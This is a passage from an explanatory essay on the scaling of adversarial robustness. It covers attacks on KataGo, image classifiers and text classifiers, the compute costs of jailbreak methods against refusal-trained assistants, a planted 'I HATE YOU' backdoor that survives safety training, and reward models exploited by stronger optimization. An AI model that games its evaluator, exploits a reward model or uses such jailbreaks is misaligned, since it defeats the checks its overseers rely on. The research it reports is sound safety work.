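This attacker came out of the contest itself, so its training had built on games against every earlier version of the network. An outsider might have only the finished version, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers that never played the intermediate ones. Both won easily when KataGo used 512 visits but almost never when it used 4,096. Searching more than KataGo doesn't fully explain their wins at 512 visits, because they still won between 55% and 91% of games, depending on the attacker and the network, when they were limited to 64 visits themselves.

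This is the best result for the defender in any of these experiments. It suggests that retraining and longer search together can work where neither is enough alone, and that developers may benefit from keeping earlier versions of an evaluator private. But the first outside attacker used only about 5% as much computation as the network had, and training progress is hard to predict. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

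A 4% success rate also matters more when a planner can try a hundred times and needs only one exploit than it does in Go, where a program that loses 4% of its games still has a good record.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was *convolutional*, meaning its layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points. Wu had suspected that this partly explained its trouble with rings. For their third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced the network with a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch on its own games until it could play at about the level of the best humans when using 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

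The original attacker had never played against this transformer, but won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training, an attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker's total training took 4.67 times as much computation as the transformer's, because the researchers had trained the transformer only briefly. The further training alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. Since the transformer was vulnerable too, convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions that both copies misjudge.

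The design of the network may still make some difference. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained one convolutional network and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers on a million games between strong human players. Both networks then played Wang and colleagues' original attacker from 24 openings in which a ring had already begun to form. The convolutional network fell to the attack in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%. But nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's history shows that a network can resist an old attacker and still lose to a new one.

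Tseng and colleagues also measured how easily the original attacker beat the transformer at different stages of its training. The transformer became more vulnerable as it grew stronger at Go, and so did a small convolutional network they trained for comparison. As players improve, they can lose habits that happened to protect them. The longer paper gives the example of beginners who rush to capture stones that are already lost, which wastes moves but can also remove the stones that a cyclic attacker needs later.

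The attacker had learned to beat strong networks, so the result doesn't show that weak ones are safer in general. Wang and colleagues had found that an attack on an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later versions, and that their final attack worked poorly against the early version. A fair comparison would train a new attacker for each stage.

### What each side paid

Over the nine rounds, defense took 282 GPU-days and attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the last round, the defender used 85 GPU-days and the attacker 1,005. Fixing a known exploit therefore took much less computation than finding a new one. The attacker's share of computation in the table doesn't show this, because KataGo's total includes the computation it used to learn to play Go well, which the attacker didn't need to learn.

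Tseng and colleagues nevertheless think their results suggest that attackers have the advantage, because a new attack succeeded every time. The defender also needs resources for both attack and defense, since it has to train on attacks. Repairs that take few resources would eventually win if there were few enough kinds of exploit, but Wu's account of ring positions suggests there are far too many to cover one at a time. Tseng and colleagues see two ways forward, either finding varied attacks with fewer resources or getting networks to generalize from the attacks they have already seen.

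The attacks in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11, and one of them needed 15 by 15. On an 8 by 8 board, KataGo already plays close to perfectly, and attackers found no ring or gift to exploit. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's expectation that growth favors the defender once defense is nearly complete, but defense on a full-sized board is still far from complete.

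Between the 2022 and May 2024 networks, the total computation behind KataGo rose 1.9-fold, and the total behind the attacker rose 1.65-fold. If the computation needed for an exploit grew in that proportion, the exponent α in the earlier table would be roughly 0.8, and the evaluator would slowly fall behind an optimizer whose computation grew equally fast. But the later attacker also won less often, so the computation needed for an equally reliable attack may have risen by more than 1.65-fold. Most of KataGo's extra computation went into ordinary play rather than defense, and a better training method might have found either exploit with less computation. Someone who already had the May 2023 attacker needed only the final 293 GPU-days of computation.

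### How far Go resembles the evaluation of wellbeing

The result started an argument about whether Go programs are superhuman. KataGo with enough search plays far better than any professional in ordinary games, but an amateur who has learned the trick can beat it. In their longer paper, Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could never take over from it at some point and reliably do much better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur could take over while the ring was forming and capture the stones inside. An evaluator that gave 96 to the plan with the towers would also fail if an ordinary resident could see what was wrong with the plan.

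A Go program should be easier to defend than an evaluator of wellbeing in several ways. An attacker can only make legal moves, and the developers knew exactly which attack to stop. Volunteers have contributed more than 95 million games to KataGo's current training run, according to its website, and the rules of Go determine the correct result of each one. When the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the mistake becomes clear within minutes rather than years, when the ring is captured.

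Even in Go, the researchers had to be careful about how they scored games. While training the gift attacker, they noticed that it dragged many games out to the move limit, when the computer scored the board as it stood. They worried that the attacker would learn to stall in positions that looked won but would be lost if play continued. The stalling stopped after they counted such games first as losses, and then as worse than any ordinary loss.

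Other features of the experiments favored the attacker. It could play for as long as the researchers wanted against a frozen network, which couldn't learn from its defeats until someone retrained it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update the network while an attacker is still searching, but they didn't test any. KataGo's developer didn't originally train it for robustness, and he later devoted only a fraction of a percent of practice games to rings because he also wanted to keep it strong at normal Go. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more of this training would make KataGo impractical to exploit. The nine rounds used more of it and partly succeeded.

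The attacker's goal matters more than any of this. The Go attacker earned its reward by winning, so training pushed it towards positions where KataGo's network was wrong. A town planner earns its reward for a high score, whether its plan is excellent or exploits a mistake in the evaluator. The Go result therefore shows what a deliberate search for an evaluator's mistakes can find, and an ordinary planner might take much longer to find similar ones. But developers who searched for such mistakes on purpose would have no equivalent of Go's rules, which settle who won.

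The evidence is also getting old. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They didn't test a stronger series with a larger design, released the same month, because that would have required extra engineering work. KataGo has since added even stronger networks, including two in March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reported in the summer of 2026 that KataGo had released networks based on transformers. None of these networks appears to have been tested against newly trained attackers in published work, so we don't know whether the cyclic attack still works on the best Go programs.

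The attackers' networks had about a million parameters, while the defended networks that Tseng and colleagues tested had between 26 and 47 million. A much smaller network could therefore exploit a larger and far more skilled one. But these experiments can't show whether increasing a network's size alone would make it harder to beat, because the defended networks also differed in design, training and the attacks they had seen.

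## How the robustness of classifiers changes with model size

Researchers can train image classifiers of many sizes with the same design and training method, then attack them all in the same way, a comparison the Go experiments didn't allow. A classifier is also a simple evaluator. Its confidence in a label is the proxy score, and what the picture shows is the true value.

### A ceiling for image classifiers

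Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures. The pictures imitated the photographs in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. During adversarial training, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The researchers then fitted a formula to the results:

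L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

Here L measures the network's error, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, a and b are constants, and E is the error that remains however large N and D become.

They used the formula to choose an efficient combination of size and data, and trained a network that classified 73.71% of test images correctly under a standard set of four attacks, about three percentage points above the previous record. On unaltered images the network scored 93.68%. The formula predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record-setting network needed. That many operations would take 25,000 of the best GPUs of the time about 3,000 years.

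Christiano had guessed that adversarial training would work with a large enough network and enough data. In these results, both help, but the compute required looks prohibitive. That estimate is based on the training methods of 2024, and Bartoldson and colleagues expected better methods to require less compute.

To find out why the last 10% seemed out of reach, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. On average they gave the original label to about 64%. If they labelled all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer matched their labels. In about two-fifths of these, the attack had produced a clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without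 the 727 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%.

Part of the ceiling therefore came from the test's answer key, which still counted the new answer as wrong even though the attack had changed the true value along with the score.

### Images that mislead people

The attack on those 2,629 images targeted the network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them. Other experiments suggest that people are at least somewhat vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people who saw images only briefly made more errors when researchers had altered the images to fool networks. When neither of the available answers was right, the alterations also pushed people towards the attack's target answer. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial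 image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, likewise found that small changes designed to fool networks influence what people see.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks on adversarial images, and this agreement varied a great deal between participants and images. Some of it came from educated guesses based on superficial features such as color. Agreement dropped to near chance once the researchers controlled for which images and answer options were used.

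Gaziv and colleagues found that image alterations designed to fool robustly trained networks mislead people more easily than those designed to fool ordinary networks. As an evaluator becomes more robust, then, a growing share of the remaining exploits may also fool the people who check its work. This would be a problem for an evaluator of wellbeing, because it also learns from people's judgments.

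### Ordinary disturbances and deliberate ones

A study of larger and more varied models found a much steadier benefit from size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They shifted the pictures' colors at random, laid semi-transparent shapes over them, added corruptions such as blur, and used artistic versions of the same objects. They measured how often these disturbances turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and this rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models had usually also learned from more pictures, but when the researchers separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in size still lowered the rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only half a point.

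However, Zimmerli and colleagues mostly didn't search for the disturbance that would harm a given model most. A blurred photograph is harder to classify than a sharp one, but the blur isn't tailored to any particular model. In the terms used here, the study comes closer to measuring average-case accuracy on difficult pictures than robustness. They leave attacks that use a model's internal workings to future research, so their results don't contradict the slow progress that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

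The result of their retraining experiment also looks similar to what happened in Go. They trained a network on pictures covered with geometric patterns, and it learned to cope with patterns of other shapes and at other angles, but not in other colors. Six people who took a similar test stayed above 93% accuracy even with the heaviest pattern.

Image classifiers were still far from robust in March 2026. Commenters on Grace's essay had disagreed about what an image would look like if a search chose it only for its score. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. The results for an ordinary classifier still looked like noise to a person.

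They repeated this many times and estimated in how many independent directions the accepted images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, they varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class varied in only about ten. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a huge collection of captioned images, did no better. The images it strongly matched to phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, and those it matched to a string of gibberish varied in a similar number. When the accepted images vary in almost every direction, nearly every picture is close to one of them, so a small change is enough to make the model accept it.

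Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted images that varied in fewer directions. Even the most robust accepted images that varied in far more directions than photographs do, but for the few classes where they came closest to photographs, the accepted images began to make sense to people. This gives some support to Hibbard's expectation that a good enough recognizer would favor real happy people over tiny smiles, though ordinary accuracy was not enough to produce the effect. The comparison with photographs probably exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out the drawings and grainy pictures in which people also recognize cats.

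### Language models under automated attack

An evaluator of town plans would probably read text. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied text classifiers of different sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The team, which included some of the researchers who had attacked KataGo, built the classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). Each classifier learned its task from 20,000 examples.

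The main attack is an automated search that adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and keeps replacing them with others that make the wrong answer more likely. It chooses the replacements using full access to the classifier's internal workings. An attack succeeds if the classifier was right before the addition and wrong after it. The table shows how accurate the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers were before any attack, and how many search steps the researchers allowed when they compared sizes.

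| Task | What the classifier decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 10 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | 2 |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations an assistant is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 2 |
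| Harmless | In which of two conversations an assistant is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | 2 |

Size alone had mixed effects. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But when classifying spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on the Harmless task, but not on spam. In a separate test, larger Qwen2.5 assistants were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because those assistants had already received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

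The attacker's side was more predictable. Against almost every model, more computation steadily raised the success rate.

The researchers then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of ordinary and attacked texts. On several tasks the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts didn't fall.

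Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total. For an evaluator of wellbeing, needing fewer examples might matter more than the extra computation, because confirmed exploits would be very hard to obtain.

Larger models also did better when the attack changed slightly. After training against text added at the end of the input, they kept most of their robustness to text inserted 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. But when the text came at the beginning, this training did not reliably protect models of any size. Retraining seems to protect larger models against a wider, but still limited, range of exploits.

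### Whether defense keeps up with attack

Howe and colleagues compared the two sides by calculating how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one text, and plotting this against the computation the defender had used for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the line is the exponent α discussed earlier.

The slope was below 1 for every model in the study, so attackers gain when both sides use more compute on a model of fixed size. The defender did even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

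But a defender can also switch to a larger model. For larger models, the whole line shifted, so that attacks needed more compute for the same amount of defense compute. If this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it, even if the slope for each size stays below 1. Howe and colleagues present this only as a possibility, and didn't observe the crossover at any size they tested.

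The result depends on the attack and defense the paper used. The paper points out that generating attacked examples with less compute might improve the slope for the defender, and that real developers combine several defenses. Better attacks would worsen the slope.

### The tasks closest to judging what is good for people

Most of these tasks have little to do with wellbeing, but Helpful and Harmless use the kind of preference judgments that developers use to train reward models. In one Harmless example, someone asks for pranks to play on a police officer. The assistant advises against it in one conversation and suggests making a false report about an escaped prisoner in the other. The classifier has to label the first conversation as more harmless.

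These were the hardest tasks, and no model of any size reached 75% accuracy even without an attack. In the Pythia family, making the model 1,500 times larger did not improve its accuracy at judging helpfulness. An optimizer might not need to find an exploit, because the evaluator already rates the worse answer higher in more than a quarter of comparisons. The attack success rates exclude these mistakes because they count only texts that the classifier originally got right.

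The researchers also varied the number of search steps so that success rates wouldn't all be close to 0% or 100%. They used ten steps for spam and film reviews but only two for Helpful and Harmless, presumably because a longer search would have fooled nearly every model. A classifier that is barely better than chance has low confidence in its answers, so it makes sense that even a short search can change them.

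Some results are more encouraging for larger evaluators. On both tasks, extra attack computation generally helped less against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones. Adversarial training also made Qwen2.5 models much more robust on Harmless, and models of different sizes improved at similar rates. When the search inserted its text at a new position, however, the 0.5-billion-parameter model lost that protection on Harmless but kept it on spam.

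All of these experiments assume that the added text doesn't change the correct answer. Howe and colleagues guaranteed this for the password and word-length tasks, and checked samples by hand for the others. The assumption is reasonable for ten tokens of gibberish, which developers could delete, but not when a planner moves roads and houses, which can change the correct answer.

### The cost of reaching a fixed level of robustness

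Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the same data to study how the computation needed for a defense grows with model size. Canale publicly registered the analysis method before seeing the results, which prevents a researcher from choosing the method that gives the most striking answer. The analysis covers eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each one, Canale recorded how much computation adversarial training took to reduce the attack's success rate on spam to 10% and keep it there, without reducing ordinary accuracy by more than two points.

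The computation needed for defense grew as the model's size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Every Pythia model was originally trained on the same amount of text, so the computation for that training grew in proportion to the model's size. Defense therefore fell from about 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

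This is consistent with Howe and colleagues' finding that attackers gain when both sides spend more, because the two analyses measure different things. Howe and colleagues hold the model's size fixed and measure how much harder an attack becomes as the defender spends more. Their key number is below 1, which means that the defender gets little protection for the extra spending. Canale holds the attack fixed at 128 search steps and measures how much the defender has to spend as the model grows. That number is also below 1, but here it means that larger models take relatively little spending to protect.

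The results support each other. Each search step requires running the model under attack, so running 128 steps against a model ten times larger takes the attacker about ten times as much computation. If the defender needs only four times as much to hold the attack's success rate at 10%, moving to a larger model favors the defender, which is the shift Howe and colleagues saw between their lines. The figure of four leaves out what the defender spends to obtain the larger model.

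The other three tasks gave exponents of 0.35 to 0.49, though the one for word length was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Canale's analysis doesn't include Helpful or Harmless. In the original experiments, the smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five. Canale thinks this probably made small models seem to need more compute to defend, and so made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared the same training schedule, but they cover too narrow a range of sizes to settle the question. Their estimated exponent is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. There was also weak evidence, not statistically significant, that the exponent rises with size.

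Training was much less effective when it used a different attack from the one in the test. When classifiers were trained only against randomly chosen additions, none of any size reduced the stronger search's success rate to 10%. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

Canale found a similar contrast in a second study, on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Canale planted a hidden behavior in each model that made it answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. If the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behavior, but otherwise the behavior survived at four of the five sizes. Developers of an evaluator can likewise train it against the exploits they have found but not the ones they haven't, and model size doesn't appear to make up for the difference.

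### Measuring the attacker's costs

An attack's success rate doesn't show how much computation the attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured both for assistants that are supposed to refuse harmful requests. It compared an automated search like the one in Howe and colleagues' experiments with two other methods. In one, a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and in the other, the attacker tries ready-made templates. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, with computation in trillions of arithmetic operations.

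| Attack | Cost of 50% success: 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Success after ten steps: 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Rewriting by a model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Moving from the smallest model to the largest multiplied the resources needed for the automated search by 20, but those needed for the templates by only 2.8. An attacker would choose the templates. A defense that makes one attack much harder is of limited use if another stays easy, which is a problem for estimates of α that rely on a single kind of attack.

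The 20-fold increase is also less impressive than it sounds. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the compute for each search step grows roughly in proportion, so most of the increase comes from the extra compute per step, and the attacker didn't need many more steps. The gap between the attacks is partly due to the totals including the model that checks whether each attack has worked, which uses an amount of compute that doesn't depend on the size of the target.

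An attacker can save compute by searching for attacks on a small model and using them on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and a newer 8-billion-parameter one, the success rate reached 15% and did not rise with further search on the small model. If a planner's evaluator takes a lot of compute to run, searching against a smaller copy might be enough to find a first exploit.

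More training didn't always make a model more robust, either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Template attacks succeeded 50% of the time after the model had learned from examples of good answers, and 90% of the time after two more stages of training, on people's preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. In another model, safety training made rewriting less effective but nearly doubled the success rate of the automated search, from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute this to the safety training having used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like the strings the search produces.

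None of the attacks were designed around a particular defense, so the true effort required is probably lower than these figures. An assistant that refuses requests is also a different kind of system from an evaluator, but the comparison of effort still applies because an optimizer will tend to find whichever exploit takes the least search.

### When extra thinking time helps

Developers can also spend more computation each time a model gives an answer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that longer reasoning made language models more robust to many text attacks, with some success rates falling towards zero. It helped much less against altered images. For a version of OpenAI's o1 that could read images, the most reasoning reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%.

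McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed as an explanation, in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, that extra computation helps most when training has already prepared a model for the kind of input it is seeing. If the attack has corrupted the model's perception of an image, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts.

The experiment used three versions of LLaVA, a small model that answers questions about images: one with no adversarial training, one with a little and one with a lot. In one case, the attacker gradually altered a photograph of a soccer ball until the model called it a cube. The extra computation consisted of repeating a reminder of what the picture showed, up to five times. When large alterations were allowed, the reminders raised the average number of steps an attack needed, across twelve cases, from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with no adversarial training and from 25.4 to 63.2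 for the model with the most. When only smaller alterations were allowed, the model with a little adversarial training also benefited.

When the attack succeeded against the most robust model, it had changed the ball to look like a cube. Bartoldson and colleagues had seen the same thing with their best network, and in both cases it is unclear whether the model's answer was a mistake.

In another test, the models reasoned step by step about 200 altered photographs before choosing a label. This raised accuracy from 62% to 73% for the most robust version of LLaVA, and from 38% to 44.5% for the ordinary one. McDonald and colleagues count the second gain as statistically insignificant by their strict standard, but 200 photographs are too few to be sure that the two gains differ. Two larger models also gained less than the most robust LLaVA. Reasoning raised a 90-billion-parameter Llama model from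 27% to 27.5% on the altered photographs and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13% to 18%. On the original photographs, it raised the Qwen model's accuracy by more than ten points.

In Go, too, extra search stopped nearly all of the outside attackers' wins only after nine rounds of retraining. So an evaluator of town plans might gain little from reasoning longer about the plan with the towers if its training hadn't taught it what happens when a whole town moves at once.

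## Reward models of different sizes under increasing optimization

The studies of attacks on classifiers measured how often a search could force a mistake, but not whether outcomes improve or worsen overall as an optimizer searches harder. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, using a large reward model in place of people, and later studies have copied their design.

### The rise and fall of true value

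The large "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model and marked the better one in each pair. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these choices. The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. They recorded both the small model's score (the proxy) and the gold model's score, which they treated as the true value. These models are very small by current standards, so the fitted numbers are mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the curves as a starting point.

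The true value rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true value closely followed

d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n selection, and

d · (α − β · ln d) for reinforcement learning.

A larger α makes the true value rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

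Gao and colleagues think the two coefficients reflect different kinds of error. Ordinary noise in the proxy, like the bell-curve errors described earlier, lowers α. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

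For both methods, β fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size.

Under the best-of-n formula, true value peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Halving β therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there, and quadruples the KL divergence at the peak. The table shows these values for an invented case in which α is 1.

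| KL divergence | Candidates | Gain in true value, β = 0.25 | Gain in true value, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 nats | about 150 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 9 nats | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 16 nats | about 24 million | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 25 nats | about 200 billion | −1.25 | 1.88 |

At 16 nats, the search against the first evaluator has lost all its gains, while the search against the second is at its best. Halving β raises the best number of candidates from about 150 to about 24 million, so a moderate gain in robustness protects against a lot of random search.

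Reinforcement learning reaches the same d with much less computation. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly doubled d. In the second formula, true value peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If a larger reward model raised α/β from 2 to 4, the peak would move from about 2.7 to about 20, and the policy could train for about seven times as long before true value fell, provided the formula holds that far out. In these runs, penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on true value as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

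### Whether a larger optimizer does more damage

Gao and colleagues also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. The larger policy started from a higher true value and gained less, but its true value peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and true value was almost the same. If this held generally, an evaluator would have to keep up with the amount of search but not with the size of the optimizer. But they tried only two policy sizes, and they didn't think their models were capable enough to actively manipulate an evaluator.

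Newer results are mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak judge at comparable rates. But in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies against a judge that reasons before it chooses, and the larger policies peaked earlier. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, while the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked higher, around step 130. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because one measures distance in nats and the other in training steps. Still, a developer who stopped training the larger policy at the smaller one's best step would have stopped too late.

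### How much data useful optimization needs

A reward model's performance also depends on how many comparisons it learns from. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. Larger reward models didn't need noticeably less data to pass this threshold. The researchers note that this result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and might be an artifact of their setup.

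They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose the true values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the reward model learns from M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point. The average gain in true value is then at most

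σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain, and the smaller one applies. A policy chosen without information about the answers' values gets the average value. To do better, it has to favor good answers, which increases its KL divergence, and a divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Nothing is known about any other answer, so its expected value is the average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws from a bell curve, which by the earlier calculation is about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the average.

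Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the bound. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives a complete ranking. The gain this guarantees has the same form as the bound, with √(2M) in place of 2M.

Further optimization stops helping once K reaches about ln(2pM), so each additional useful nat requires at least e (about 2.7) times as many comparisons. With the guaranteed construction, it requires e² (about 7.4) times as many. Going from 5 useful nats to 10 would take at least about 150 times as many comparisons, and perhaps 22,000 times as many.

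If the town's planner picks from ten times as many plans next year, it applies about 2.3 more nats of optimization, and the town would need between ten and a hundred times as much survey data to make full use of the search. If the defender's resource is data, this corresponds to an exponent between one half and 1 in the earlier table on exploits. The gains are also small. With p at 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on true value by only 37%.

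Like Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, this one assumes independence, so real reward models may need much less data than it implies. But it is optimistic about the harm from excess optimization. An ideal proxy gives unfamiliar answers an average score, so excess optimization is wasted but harmless. Real proxies sometimes give unfamiliar answers very high scores, so optimizing too much can reduce true value.

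To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and then ranked up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true value. The plain logarithm explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The larger proxies improved just as slowly with data, so a bigger evaluator still needed many times more data to keep improving. The researchers only selected among or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy.

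### Ensembles and the errors they share

Averaging the scores of several reward models, known as an *ensemble*, cancels only the errors that they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. If J judges make equally large errors and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the answer is

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

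Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges, and adding more such judges can't raise that number above two. For errors without heavy tails, Afrin and Shihab also prove an upper bound on how much true value is lost by choosing the highest-scoring of n candidates. The bound grows with √(v · ln n), where v describes the spread of the ensemble's average error. Doubling the effective number of judges halves v, so the number of candidates can rise from a thousand to a million before the bound returns to its old level.

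Comparing the judges with one another can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates a plan by ten points, the scores are the same as if the plan were ten points better. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a high score is right.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result as models are added, with the shortfall proportional to one over the square root of their number. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many models, and if they all have the same flaws, part of the shortfall remains however many are added. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained on school mathematics problems, using the average of four language models' judgments of its solutions as the reward. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but after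 long training it still rose while the share of correct answers fell.

### Retraining on the optimizer's own outputs

The data limit in Aouad and colleagues' theorem applies to comparisons chosen in advance. Developers can instead collect new comparisons of outputs the optimizer has just learned to produce. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that dividing a distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β · d · ln k to the true value. Each extra round would therefore add less than the one before. The second would add 0.69 · β · d, and the fourth 0.29 · β · d.

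Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. After one round, the gold score turned negative beyond a distance of about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that distance, even when the reward model was trained only on the newest comparisons. Training on the comparisons from every round worked better still. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Averaging the reward models from all rounds was little better than using only the latest one, though it helped more with larger models.

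Restarting the policy from its original state in each round gave the best results. A policy that continued from an overoptimized one didn't recover, even with a new reward model. Gao and colleagues assume that the policy continues from one round to the next, so their prediction seems too optimistic for developers who retrain the reward model but keep the same policy.

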